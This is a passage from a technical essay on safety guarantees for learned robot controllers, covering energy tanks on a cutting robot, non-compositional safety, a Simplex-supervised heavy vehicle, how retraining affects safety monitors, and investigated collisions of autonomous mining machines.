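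An energy tank is a number in the controller's software that records how much energy the policy's commands may still add. H is the energy of the moving arm and a spring of fixed stiffness, T is the level of the tank, F is the external force, v is the saw's velocity relative to the set-point, and D is the power lost to damping. The extra force that arises when the stiffness or the arm's effective inertia departs from its fixed value is w. The proof by Hathaway and colleagues, written for one direction, consists of two balances.

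For the arm: dH/dt = Fv + wv − D.

For the tank: dT/dt = σD − wv.

The number σ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the damping loss that the controller credits to the tank. The sum is

d(H + T)/dt = Fv − (1 − σ)D ≤ Fv,

which is the condition for passivity. The policy influences the arm's energy through wv, and this term cancels. Nothing in the calculation depends on how the policy chose the stiffness, so the result holds for a newly trained network, an old one or a random one.

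When the tank is nearly empty, the controller sets w to zero and the arm continues with its fixed stiffness. Califano and colleagues show that designers can't avoid this interruption by choosing a formula for the tank's energy that never reaches zero. The approach fails even for a 1 kg mass under a constant force of 1 N. If the tank starts with 1 J, the mass uses it all up in 1.4 seconds, and the tank's internal variable goes to minus infinity.

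Hathaway and colleagues tested the tank with what amounts to a downstream change. They trained a policy with an ordinary controller whose damping was just strong enough to prevent overshoot, then reduced the damping in steps to a tenth of that level without changing the policy. With the ordinary controller at low damping, the policy changed the stiffness rapidly in response to the growing errors, and the simulated arm violated its workspace and joint limits. With the tank, the arm still oscillated but finished the cut within its limits.

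The engineer must also choose how much energy the tank holds at the start. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains that too little can disable the policy's commands before the task is complete, and too much can let the arm stray far from its intended position. The proof holds for any finite amount. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) concludes that a naively chosen tank has no connection to any safety guarantee.

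### Energy that the tank does not count

The force w contains only the effects of changing stiffness and inertia. The policy's other commands, feed rate and depth, move the set-point, and the tank's balance does not include the energy this uses. If the saw advances steadily at 25 mm/s against a resistance of 10 N, the arm does 0.25 J of work on the material every second. But the saw and the set-point move at the same speed, so v is zero, and so is every term in the tank's balance. The derivation also assumes that the set-point does not accelerate, which is false whenever the policy changes the feed rate. The proof therefore holds regardless of the policy only for its stiffness commands.

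The more general design by Califano and colleagues would close this gap. In that design, w can be the whole control force, and the tank drains at a rate of w times the arm's actual velocity. The steady cut would then use 0.25 J per second, so a tank with 2 J would run out after 8 seconds unless a supervising program refilled it, and someone would have to justify the refills.

A much larger flow of energy comes from the saw's own motor. The simulated saw has a radius of 25 mm and turns 1,000 times a minute, so its teeth move at 2.6 m/s. A cutting force of 10 N at that speed takes 26 W, about a hundred times the power needed for the feed. The milling study's energy balance leaves out this power. Hathaway and colleagues treat everything beyond the wrist as the environment and assume that it is passive, but a powered saw is not passive, because its motor can push energy back into the arm. This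 can easily happen in climb milling, which they simulated, because the teeth tend to pull the saw forward along its path.

The inequality for the arm and tank still holds with the saw running, but it no longer implies that the contact is stable. A more powerful saw would increase the energy available to destabilise the arm, and the tank would not account for the increase.

### Force after a change of material, policy or blade

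Even a correct energy limit does not limit force. If energy E goes into a contact that behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the force peaks when the spring has absorbed all of it, at

F = √(2kE).

With 2 J of energy and a contact stiffness of 10 kN/m, the peak force is 200 N. If the next workpiece is stiffer, at 1 MN/m, the same 2 J produce 2,000 N. The robot stays within its energy limit in both cases. To keep the force at 200 N on the stiffer workpiece, the engineer would have to cut the limit to 0.02 J, and the tank would then block the 0.3 J change of stiffness described earlier. A contract that uses an energy limit to guarantee a force limit must therefore assume a maximum contact stiffness.

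An energy limit also doesn't restrict how fast the energy is delivered, which *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* describes as equally important for safety. The same review calls equating passivity with safety a frequent misconception. Passivity doesn't restrict position either. A passive arm could guide a spinning saw through a battery's cover and into a cell, so the robot would need a separate limit on depth, such as one enforced by a control barrier function.

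Retraining can change forces considerably. In *Imitation learning for sim-to-real adaptation of robotic cutting policies*, Hathaway, Stolkin and Rastegarpanah (2023) tested learned policies on the real arm by cutting the four earlier materials and aluminium. One policy learned from scratch in a simulator that the researchers had corrected with data from 14 real cuts. Its average force was higher than the original policy's on every material, by 31% on plastic and 93% on cardboard, and each cut took about four times as long. Another policy learned to imitate the original's actions in the corrected simulator and produced slightly lower forces than the original on all five materials. The controller has no energy tank. If it had one, all three policies would satisfy the same passivity inequality, so an engineer could not use the guarantee to identify the policy that presses nearly twice as hard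 on cardboard.

In *End-to-end example-based sim-to-real RL policy transfer based on neural stylisation*, Hathaway, Rastegarpanah and Stolkin (2026) cut the same five materials with a saw that had twice as many teeth as the one in training. In the force model, doubling the teeth at the same feed and saw speed halves the chip thickness and doubles the number of teeth in the material, so the K_c part of the total force stays the same and the Kₑ part doubles. On the stiffer materials, the original policy made the saw wobble sideways, which the researchers attribute to unstable contact caused by the combined stiffness of the arm and the material. They then adapted the policy with 148 recorded real cuts. On flat workpieces, this lowered the average force by 1.3 N and the path deviation by 1.5 mm. The real robot also differed from the simulation in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate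 the effect of the teeth.

This controller has no tank either, although tanks are meant to prevent unstable contact. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) reports a tank around a learned policy on a real arm, which pushed a box and slid an object through a maze, but neither task involved a powered tool. Other researchers account for energy use during training instead. In *RoboNinja* (2023), Xu, Xian and colleagues train a knife robot to slice soft fruit from a hard core by imitating simulated cuts chosen partly for low energy use. The resulting policy tends to use little energy, but retraining could remove that tendency.

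### Which properties survive combination

Passivity survives because stored energies add up and the connection contributes nothing. Many other desirable properties do not.

| Each part on its own | The parts together |
|---|---|
| is passive | are passive, if the connection creates no energy |
| pushes with at most 100 N | can push a shared object with 200 N |
| settles down after a disturbance | may never settle down |
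| cannot cause a forbidden outcome | may be able to cause it |

Two quantities that are each stable alone can become unstable when they influence each other. Suppose x changes at the rate −x + 2y and y at the rate −y + 2x. If y is held at zero, x dies away, and y does the same if x is held at zero. If neither is held and both start at 1, both grow as eᵗ.

*Safety is Non-Compositional*, a preprint by Spera (2026), covers the last row of the table. In his model, a system has a set of capabilities, and rules determine which capabilities together produce another. The closure of a set is the set plus everything the rules eventually produce from it. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. His theorem is that there are safe sets A and B whose union is unsafe.

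The proof needs three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. If f is forbidden, {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe, but their combination is not. For the milling robot, u₁ could be a spinning saw, u₂ an arm that can reach a battery cell, and f a cut cell. The saw and the arm would each pass if tested separately.

The model assumes that systems never lose capabilities and that combining systems pools what they have. The theorem also depends on a rule with at least two prerequisites. If every rule had only one, any chain leading to f would start from a single capability, and the part that owned it could reach f alone, so that part would not have counted as safe. Such rules are common, at least in software. Spera found steps that needed several capabilities at once in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two benchmarks for AI agents that use software tools. He notes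 that these are dependencies rather than accidents.

Spera concludes that an architecture that validates components individually and then combines them "has no formal guarantee of system-level safety". That follows if validating a component means testing it alone, but not if it means verifying a contract. A valid contract for the arm would have to say that the arm cuts no cell provided that nobody mounts a powered saw on it. A contract without that proviso would be false, and a correct verification would reject it. Mounting the saw breaks the proviso, so the assume-guarantee rule no longer applies and no one can derive that the combination is safe. Spera distinguishes his result from assume-guarantee reasoning on the ground that neither component violates its guarantee. He is right about that, but checking the contracts would still reveal the problem, because the combination violates the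 arm's assumption.

He also reasons from parts to the whole in his own remedy. He proves in another theorem that a combination is unsafe exactly when the pooled capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, one that becomes safe if any member is removed. Engineers can check this from each part's list of capabilities and the shared rules, without assembling the system. Listing all the minimal sets in advance can be impractical. If f requires one capability from each of 20 pairs, there are 2²⁰ minimal sets, more than a million. However, engineers can check one particular combination by computing a single closure.

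Spera's own three-capability example contradicts the preprint's separate claim that added capabilities bring diminishing returns. Starting from no capabilities, u₁ or u₂ alone adds one, but both together add three. The main theorem does not rely on this claim.

Contracts and closures both work only if someone has written down the dangerous interaction. In the milling study, the passivity assumption would rule out a powered saw only if the engineer counts the saw as part of the environment. If the engineer counts it as part of the arm, the energy balance has no term for the saw's motor, and the engineer could approve a new saw after checking only that the workpiece is passive.

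## A heavy vehicle driven by a neural network under two supervising layers

Rushby recommends runtime monitors and fallback controllers as protection against unforeseen interactions. Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, built both into a heavy wheeled robot driven by a neural network. A lower safety layer hands control to a fallback controller if the wheel speed strays too far from the desired speed. A higher layer supervises whichever controller is active and shuts the robot down if the error exceeds a wider limit.

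### The vehicle and its network

Heydari Shahna's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization*, lists the study as an unpublished manuscript and gives the robot's dimensions as 2 × 4 × 1.5 m. The study gives the robot's mass as 6,000 kg in most places but 4,836 kg in one. The robot steers by running the wheels on one side faster than those on the other. On each side, an electric motor turns a hydraulic pump, which drives two hydraulic motors that turn the wheels through gearboxes.

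Each side of the vehicle has its own small network, which takes the desired wheel speed and outputs the speed at which the electric motor should turn. To train the networks, the researchers gradually raised the motor speed and recorded the resulting wheel speed. They collected a million pairs for each side, or about 17 minutes of data at 1,000 measurements a second. From these pairs, the networks learned which motor speed produces a given wheel speed.

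During operation, the networks never receive the measured wheel speed. If mud or a worn pump slows the wheels, the networks keep commanding the same motor speed. The robot depends on the safety layers and the fallback controller to respond to any change in the machine, because only they use the measurements.

### Two limits and a latch

The lower layer calculates the error e, which is the measured wheel speed minus the desired one, and compares its size with a limit ζ that tightens over time. In the final experiment the limit was

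ζ(t) = 0.02e^(−0.35t) + 0.02 metres per second.

It starts at 0.04 m/s, which allows for the jolt when the vehicle starts moving, and falls to within 3% of its final value of 0.02 m/s after ten seconds.

The command to the motor is α₁ times the network's output plus α₂ times the fallback controller's output. At first α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0. When the error first reaches ζ, the two values swap, and a latch keeps them swapped for the rest of the run even if the error shrinks. Switching back and forth between controllers can make a machine unstable, and the latch prevents this. But even a brief disturbance that pushes the error to ζ leaves the robot without its more accurate controller until someone restarts the system.

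The higher layer uses a wider limit, o(t), of the same form. In the final experiment o(t) settled at 0.04 m/s, although one passage of the study gives 0.03 m/s for errors in one direction. The robot shuts down if the error reaches o(t).

Both limits apply to wheel speed, not position. Suppose one side runs 0.019 m/s too fast, just inside the lower limit. A robot 2 m wide then turns at about 0.01 radians per second, or more than 30 degrees per minute, and neither layer responds. The path-planning software must detect the drift and correct the desired speeds.

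### What the stability proof covers

The fallback is a robust adaptive controller, meaning that it tolerates disturbances of unknown size and adjusts its own strength. It sets the motor speed to

n = −½ke − γθe/(o² − e²).

Here k and γ are positive constants, and θ is a gain that rises when the error is large compared with the limit and otherwise decays. The fraction e/(o² − e²) makes the controller react far more strongly as the error e approaches the limit o. With o at 0.04 m/s, the fraction is about 7 for an error of 0.01 m/s, 43 for 0.03 m/s and almost 500 for 0.039 m/s.

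The formula also explains part of the fallback's lower accuracy. It gives a motor speed of zero when the error is zero, so the controller can keep the wheels turning only if they run slightly below the target speed. Heydari Shahna and Mattila attribute the lower accuracy to a general trade-off between robustness and responsiveness.

Their proof uses the quantity

V = ½ log(o²/(o² − e²)) + ½A(θ − θ*)²,

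where A describes how strongly the wheels respond to the motor and θ* is a constant that depends on the disturbance. The first term is zero when there is no error and becomes infinite at the limit. They show that dV/dt ≤ −μV + ℓ, where μ and ℓ are positive constants and ℓ grows with the disturbance. It follows that

V(t) ≤ V₀e^(−μt) + ℓ/μ,

with V₀ the value at handover. V therefore stays finite and the error never reaches o. If V stays below 1, for example, the error stays below 93% of the limit. The study calls this uniform exponential stability, but because ℓ is not zero, the inequality shows only that the error settles into a range around zero.

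The proof assumes that the error is inside the wider limit at handover, that A is positive, and that the disturbance and the desired acceleration are bounded. It sets no specific limit on the size of the disturbance. This is possible only because the formula can call for any motor speed and the proof assumes that the motor reaches it. Heydari Shahna and Mattila acknowledge that real actuators have limits, and that beyond them the higher layer must shut the robot down. But the inequality doesn't include a maximum motor speed, so an engineer cannot use the proof to calculate how large a disturbance the robot can withstand.

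The proof covers the robot only from the moment of handover, so it establishes nothing about the network. Before handover, the robot relies on the lower layer to detect a large error.

### The tests

In the first experiment, the network drove the robot around a circle with a radius of 6 m, and the error stayed within the lower limit for all 200 seconds. One lap in that time means an average speed of about 0.19 m/s, much slower than walking.

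The fallback controller then drove the same circle alone. The wheel speed first overshot by about 0.03 m/s and settled after two to three seconds. At 130 seconds, the researchers raised the motor commands on both sides by 8%, and the errors stayed within the wider limit.

The third experiment used the complete system on an S-shaped path. At 82 seconds, the researchers raised the commands by 15%. The network's error passed the lower limit, the fallback took over, and the wheels were following the desired speeds again by about 84 seconds. The reported handover time, 80.001 seconds, is before the disturbance and is presumably a misprint. The error never reached the higher limit, so the experiments did not test the shutdown.

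These disturbances were mild. The left wheels were moving at about 0.15 m/s, so if wheel speed is proportional to motor speed, a 15% increase produces an error of 0.0225 m/s, barely enough to trigger the handover. An 8% increase would have produced an error of 0.012 m/s and left the network in control. The disturbance also made the wheels turn too fast, so the fallback had to reduce the motor speed. The experiment therefore shows that the handover works, but not that the motors have enough force to overcome a heavy load or a steep slope.

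### The Simplex pattern and its conditions

The robot follows a design called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that does the work without a safety guarantee, a fallback controller, and a runtime monitor that determines when the fallback should take over. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents the design as a way to change control software safely while a machine is running. The untrusted part, originally new software, is now often a neural network. Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer for learned controllers, with thresholds that engineers calibrate from tests.

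Nesti and colleagues also isolate the monitor and fallback from the network by putting them in a protected partition of the same computer, while the network runs under an ordinary operating system. If the network's output arrives late, the monitor can treat the delay as a fault and switch to the fallback. They tried the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover.

In a Simplex system, the monitor must detect trouble in time for the fallback to work. On the heavy robot, the two limits are 0.02 m/s apart once they have settled. If a fault makes the wheel speed drift away at 0.5 m/s², the error crosses that gap in 40 milliseconds. The fallback must take effect within that time, and any lag in the pump and hydraulic motors counts toward it.

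The fallback must also be able to recover from the state the machine is in when the fallback takes over. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it brings the machine back to normal. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, build a monitor based on this set for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. Before the monitor passes on a command from the learned controller, it predicts where the command would take the robot. It allows the command only if at least one of several fallback controllers could recover from there.

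The same controller has different regions in different circumstances, such as a sharp left bend and a sharp right bend. Jäger and colleagues calculate the regions in advance for narrow ranges of curvature, and during operation the monitor accepts only states that lie in the regions for all the curvatures ahead. The calculation takes 0.028 milliseconds on average. The learned controller regains control once the robot is well inside a small region around the path.

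Finally, the actuators need enough force to carry out the fallback's commands. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine moves, so a Simplex system designed for the intact machine may no longer work. Deliberately modifying the machine can have the same effect.

### A heavier load, weaker hydraulics and a retrained network

The aim of Heydari Shahna's thesis is a modular method that does not depend on the machine's energy source and makes later modifications easier. The fallback's formula supports this aim because it contains neither mass nor pump constants. But the physical values still determine whether the method works, as they do for the "model-free" filter on the surgical robot.

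A heavier load can leave the fallback unable to recover, because it lengthens the stopping distance, as the heavier blade did on the cutting machine. If a 6,000 kg vehicle stops in 2 m, it needs 3 m with another 3,000 kg on board, so a monitor that hands over 2.5 m from an obstacle leaves enough room to stop the empty vehicle but not the loaded one. Jäger and colleagues could include the load among the conditions for which they calculate regions, but their method covers only the range they chose at the design stage. The load also uses up motor force. On a 10-degree slope, gravity pulls the empty vehicle downhill with about 10 kilonewtons and the loaded one with about 15.

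Weaker hydraulics may not supply enough force. Suppose a worn pump leaks and the wheels turn 10% slower than they should. At 0.15 m/s the error is 0.015 m/s and the network stays in control, but at 0.3 m/s the error is 0.03 m/s and the fallback takes over. The fallback then raises the motor speed until the wheels roughly keep up, so someone looking only at the wheel speed would miss the wear. In the first experiment, the right motor averaged about 730 rpm. If wear halved the wheel speed produced at a given motor speed, the motor would need about 1,460 rpm to compensate, which a motor with a maximum of 1,200 rpm could not provide.

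This does not show up in the proof, because the inequality holds for every positive A, even though halving A doubles the part of ℓ that comes from a given disturbance. The higher layer would still shut the robot down once the error reached the wider limit. On a slope, the robot would then need a brake that does not depend on the weakened hydraulics.

Retraining the network does not change the fallback or the two limits, so the argument about what happens after handover still applies, much as the milling robot's energy limit still held after retraining. It is less certain that the monitor will detect errors in time, because a new network might make errors that grow faster or that the monitor does not measure.

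### When a better driver makes the monitor worse

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested how retraining a neural network affects the monitor that supervises it. In their simulated car, the network controlled steering and braking directly from camera images. The monitor, which had no learned parts, used a laser scanner to estimate the distance and relative speed of obstacles, and braked if a collision was imminent.

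The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and drove each version through 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. They first recorded every run without the monitor, then replayed the runs and allowed the monitor to brake during the last two seconds before each crash. They define the monitor's coverage as the share of these crashes that it prevents, so the crash rate with the monitor is the rate without it multiplied by one minus the coverage.

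The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had the most training. Crash rates are per kilometre.

| Traffic | Crash rate without monitor | Coverage | Crash rate with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

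In all four conditions, the fifth network drove more safely than the second when alone, but the car with the monitor crashed more often with the fifth network than with the second. An engineer who assumed that the coverage measured with the second network still applied to the fifth would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual average was 0.174.

Terrosi and colleagues explain that the better network handles many easy hazards and leaves the monitor with harder ones. That accounts for the lower coverage but not for the additional crashes. With twice the vehicles, the second network would crash about 69 times in 100 km without the monitor. The monitor would prevent 52 of those crashes and leave 17. For the fifth network, the figures are 51, 31 and 20. If training had only removed crashes that the monitor could prevent, 17 would still have remained, so the fifth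 network must also have caused more crashes of the kinds that the monitor could not prevent.

The study cannot show how common this is, because the car still drove very poorly and the researchers followed only one course of training. The fifth version of the network was safer than the first in every condition, even with the monitor. The replay method also excluded crashes that the monitor might cause, for example by braking in front of another car. Terrosi and colleagues present their numbers as proof that the effect can occur, and conclude that engineers must test the network and monitor together after every change to the network.

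A monitor built on a proof is less exposed to this problem. Jäger and colleagues calculate regions for the fallback controllers, so retraining the learned controller does not change those regions. But the monitor's predictions must be accurate. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one step ahead was enough to keep the robot safe. Finding out how far ahead the monitor must predict for a real robot required a more realistic simulator. A retrained controller that drives more abruptly could make predictions that far ahead less reliable. Engineers can also build monitors that check the assumptions behind a component's guarantee, as discussed in the aircraft case.

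The heavy robot's lower layer responds to every wheel-speed error above its limit, whichever network is driving. This works well for a network that only converts one speed into another. If engineers replaced that network with one that also chose the path, the robot could hit a wall while its wheels turned at exactly the desired speeds.

### Checking the supervisor

The monitor and the switching rules are also software and may contain mistakes. *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro, 2025) shows how to check such a supervisor on a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light, which can injure people's eyes. A learned detector reports whether a nearby person has been trained to work with the robot and whether they are in a green, yellow or red zone. The safety controller, which is not learned, chooses the response. If a trained person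 is in the green zone, it triggers only a sound. If an untrained person is in the green zone or a trained person is in the yellow zone, the robot also slows down. If an untrained person is in the yellow zone or anyone is in the red zone, the robot turns off the light and stops.

The researchers described the controller as a set of state machines, which list its possible states and the events that move it from one to another. They used a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of events in such a description. Within seconds, it confirmed that the required response always follows a detection within two time units and that the controller never gets stuck.

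The same method would suit the heavy robot's supervisor, which has only three states: network, fallback and shutdown. Heydari Shahna and Mattila define R = ζ² − e², which is positive as long as the error is within the lower limit. Their equations and algorithm switch the fallback on when R falls to zero or below, but their written description twice mistakenly gives the condition as R ≥ 0. A programmer who followed the description would activate the fallback at the start, and the robot would add the fallback's command to the network's. A model checker given the rule that only one controller may be active would find this mistake at the first step.

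The result for the strawberry robot depends on the detector's report changing at most once per time unit. A faster camera could violate this assumption even if the safety controller stayed the same. The proof also begins with a detection, so it does not cover a person the detector misses. In laboratory tests, the detector classified 94% of cases correctly, well above the 70% that Adam and colleagues had calculated was necessary.

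The proof shows that the controller issues a stop command on time when a person is in the red zone. The model doesn't include the brakes or the load, so a heavier lamp could make the red zone too small without affecting the proof.

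## Mining machines that followed their instructions and still collided

Some open-pit mines run bulldozers and haul trucks without anyone in the cab. The control software keeps each machine on its assigned route, and people on the site have to keep that route clear. On 27 May 2019, at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, a bulldozer operating autonomously reversed into an excavator with an operator inside. The bulldozer was where it had been assigned to work and was following its programme. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) gives the results of an investigation by the regulator, the mine's owner Peabody Energy and worker representatives. It describes the bulldozer as driving to programmed GPS coordinates and doesn't describe any part of the controller as learned.

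### The collision in slot 16

Bulldozers at Wilpinjong remove the rock above the coal. Each works in its own strip, called a slot, where it pushes material forward, reverses to the back and starts again. The highwall, a steep rock face, stands behind the slots. An excavator works along its foot, clearing the area the bulldozers reverse into. It normally works in one half of the area while the bulldozers work in the other, and then they swap. The excavator piles the material it clears into a bank, or windrow, across the back of the slots. A site rule also forbids manned machines to enter an active slot.

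An operator in a nearby trailer makes the first push in each slot by remote control. The bulldozer can then repeat it up to 12 times without intervention. On the day of the collision, a trainee was running three bulldozers while an experienced operator supervised. The trainee's screen showed four camera views from the selected bulldozer and two small ones from each of the others.

At the start of the shift, the excavator operator saw a bank behind slot 16. After lunch he told the trainee and the supervisor his plan, but they did not discuss where each bulldozer was working, and he believed all three had moved to the southern end. At 1.30 pm he began clearing loose rock from the highwall, moving from north to south with the bank between him and the slots. About ten minutes later he passed the end of the bank and entered slot 16 facing away from the bulldozer, which reversed into him while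 the trainee was looking for a fault on a different bulldozer.

The impact pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 m sideways into the base of the highwall. The bulldozer had not reached its programmed coordinates, so it kept reversing and hit the excavator several more times. Its tracks eventually slipped, and after five seconds the software registered a fault and stopped the machine, about 14 seconds after the first contact. The excavator operator was unhurt but needed help to get out because the collision had damaged his ladder.

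The check for slipping tracks was the only automatic protection that took effect, and it works only when an obstacle is heavy enough to hold a bulldozer back. A pickup truck in the same place would probably have slid or crumpled without making the tracks slip.

### Why neither digital boundary helped

The mine used two geofences, which are boundaries on a digital map that software compares with GPS positions. The outer one, part of the Leica MineOPS system, was meant to keep other vehicles out. It raised an alarm when a vehicle with Leica equipment crossed it, but could not stop the vehicle. The inner one, part of Caterpillar's MineStar system, was meant to keep the driverless bulldozers in, and stopped any bulldozer that was about to cross it.

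Bulldozers and manned machines cannot meet if every bulldozer stays inside the inner boundary and every manned machine stays outside the outer one, but the excavator's job was inside both. According to the NSW Resources Regulator, the excavator crossed neither boundary during the shift. The bulldozer also stayed in its area, so neither system had a crossing to detect. Neither boundary check measured the distance between two machines on the same side.

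The excavator had no MineStar equipment, so the bulldozers' software had no data on its position. Its Leica unit was not working because a sensor on the boom was damaged. Even a working unit would not have raised an alarm, because the excavator did not cross a boundary. It might have shown the trainee where the excavator was, but the trainee would have had to notice this while looking for a fault elsewhere.

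In contract terms, the bulldozer was guaranteed to stay in its area and follow its programmed path, on the assumption that nobody else would be in an active slot. The software could not check that assumption, and the mine relied instead on the earth bank, the site rule and the conversation after lunch. In Rushby's terms, the pathway was known, since the excavator worked beside the bulldozers every day.

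### Causes and background facts

The table sets out what safe operation assumed and what had become of each assumption by the time of the collision.

| Assumption | On the day | In the regulator's report |
|---|---|---|
| An earth bank separates the excavator from active slots | The bank was missing at slot 16 | Named cause |
| The bulldozers' software or their operator knows where the excavator is | No MineStar equipment, and a broken Leica unit | Named cause, though the broken sensor appears only as background |
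| The excavator operator can see the bulldozers | Piled material blocked his view | Named cause |
| The operators know which slots are active | They had not discussed it | Named cause |
| Cameras overlook the whole area | Nobody had reset them, and their picture shared a screen with another system | Named cause |
| The protections suit the number of bulldozers | One bulldozer in 2015, three in 2017, four from 2018 | Named cause: the risk assessment had not considered the increase |
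| The protections suit the excavator in use | The mine had switched to a smaller model | Background |

The investigators also cited both inconsistent training and inspections that had missed the gap in the bank. They mentioned the trainee's role and the system's age only as background.

The mine had used larger excavators but considered them less efficient. Investigators found that the smaller model's cab was at about the same height as the ripper box at the back of the bulldozer, which made the impact more dangerous for the person in the cab. A lower cab also makes it harder to see over piled material, but the regulator does not conclude that a larger excavator would have avoided the collision.

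The additional bulldozers probably mattered more. The investigators called the bank an unreliable barrier because the bulldozers moved so often during the shift. By 1.30 pm there had been at least five remote-control movements, an unusually high number. With more bulldozers, one person had more machines to watch, and there were more chances for a bulldozer to break through the bank. The mine's risk assessment had identified collision avoidance equipment as a possible extra protection, but the mine had decided it was not reasonably practicable. It installed such equipment after the collision.

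### A turning loop that existed only in the software

At Wilpinjong, the control software had no record of a change to the worksite. By contrast, at a mine in Western Australia, the control system included an intersection and loop that had no signs or markings on the ground, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. During a night shift, a control room operator directed an autonomous haul truck to turn right at the intersection and drive around the loop to get under an excavator's bucket. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not expect the turn and tried to swerve on recognising it. The vehicles collided, which left the driver with minor injuries and the truck badly damaged.

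The truck detected the cart in its path, but at about 40 km/h it could not respond in time. If the truck took one second to react and then braked at 2 m/s², it would travel 42 m and take about 6.6 seconds to stop. A cart approaching at the same speed would cover 73 m in that time, so the truck would have to recognise the danger from 115 m away. But until the truck started to turn, the cart was presumably just a vehicle in the opposite lane.

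The cart also had a display that showed the driver the truck's intended path. WorkSafe WA found that the driver was still not fully aware of that path, and named inadequate change management for planning and assigning roads as a contributory cause. Someone had released the loop for use before it was marked on the ground. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), lists this failure as a risk.

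### Trucks that restarted while people were boarding

A protection can also stop working because someone removes the condition that triggered it. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, the department then responsible for mine safety in Western Australia, describes such a near miss. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two autonomous trucks stopped. Staff believed the trucks had lost contact with the network and could not restart, so two operators went to recover them by hand.

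The trucks were still connected. Other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the system had projected a "safety bubble" around those vehicles that kept the trucks from moving. As the operators were about to board, somebody deactivated the last of these vehicles, as instructed. This removed the bubble, and the trucks resumed their last command. They sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

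The trucks had been in exception mode, a temporary stop, but they needed to be suspended for the operators to approach safely. Lights on the trucks showed which mode they were in, but the operators did not look at the lights. DMIRS adds that earlier network problems may have dulled the operators' sense of danger and that staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls.

A latch that only a restart releases, like the one on the heavy wheeled robot, would have kept the trucks stationary after the bubble disappeared. It would also have slowed production, because someone would have had to restart each truck after every brief network fault.

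Incidents still occur during recovery work. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) for 22 to 28 December records that a worker who lubricates machinery boarded an autonomous truck without the required protection. A month earlier, the Government of British Columbia (2025) reported that an autonomous truck slid, a guide took control of it, and it slid backwards for more than 80 m when the guide tried to move it.

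### Roads that no longer match the assumed grip

A road's surface can change within minutes without anyone deciding to change it. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026) for 23 February to 1 March lists two loaded autonomous trucks that slid, one of which ended up in the oncoming lane. The province's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026) for a week in late June records two empty ones that slid on ramps and spun 180 degrees, one beside a grader and the other while travelling at about 47 km/h.

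A truck's stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. On a ramp that descends 1 m in every 10 m, part of the tires' grip offsets gravity. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a truck can brake at about 3.9 m/s² and stops from 47 km/h in 22 m. If rain lowers the coefficient to 0.2, it can brake at only about 1 m/s² and needs 87 m. At 0.1, it cannot stop. To keep the stopping distance at 22 m when the coefficient is 0.2, someone would have to halve the speed limit.

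Somebody therefore has to notice that the weather has changed and enter the new speed limit. After two autonomous trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, BHP confirmed that it had not applied its speed restrictions because the weather had changed suddenly, according to the trade outlet Fully Loaded.

Trucks with drivers slide too, and the British Columbian summaries include several such cases. The summaries do not give operating hours, so we cannot tell from them which kind of truck slides more often. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) compares incident rates at one mine in Western Australia. From the 2014 to the 2018 financial year, trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours driven and driverless trucks averaged 866, about a tenth fewer. The most common hazard was the driver's awareness for trucks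 with drivers, and the condition of the road, including objects on it, for driverless trucks. Pascoe and colleagues conclude that automation changed the mine's risks but did not eliminate them.

Incidents from the last two years fit this pattern. In July 2026, an autonomous truck driving uphill at about 12 km/h hit a rock of roughly 1 m by 2 m, according to British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reported Incidents* (2026). In June, a light vehicle entered the path of a loaded autonomous truck at an intersection, and the truck's protection worked, but it stopped only about 3 m away.

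The causes of some recent collisions are unclear. Reuters' *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (2025) covers a collision between an autonomous truck and a mechanical shovel at BHP's copper mine in Chile. The union called it evidence of a huge risk to workers. BHP replied that nobody had been exposed and that it was still investigating.

### What the cases mean for learned controllers

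The two Western Australian reports do not describe the trucks' controllers as learned either. The incidents therefore provide no evidence about how a neural network responds to unfamiliar inputs, or about whether learned controllers have more accidents than hand-written ones. They do show that an assumption about the worksite can fail while the controller does what its designers intended, whether the controller is learned or hand-written. A neural network that received only the bulldozer's position and target would also have reversed into the excavator.

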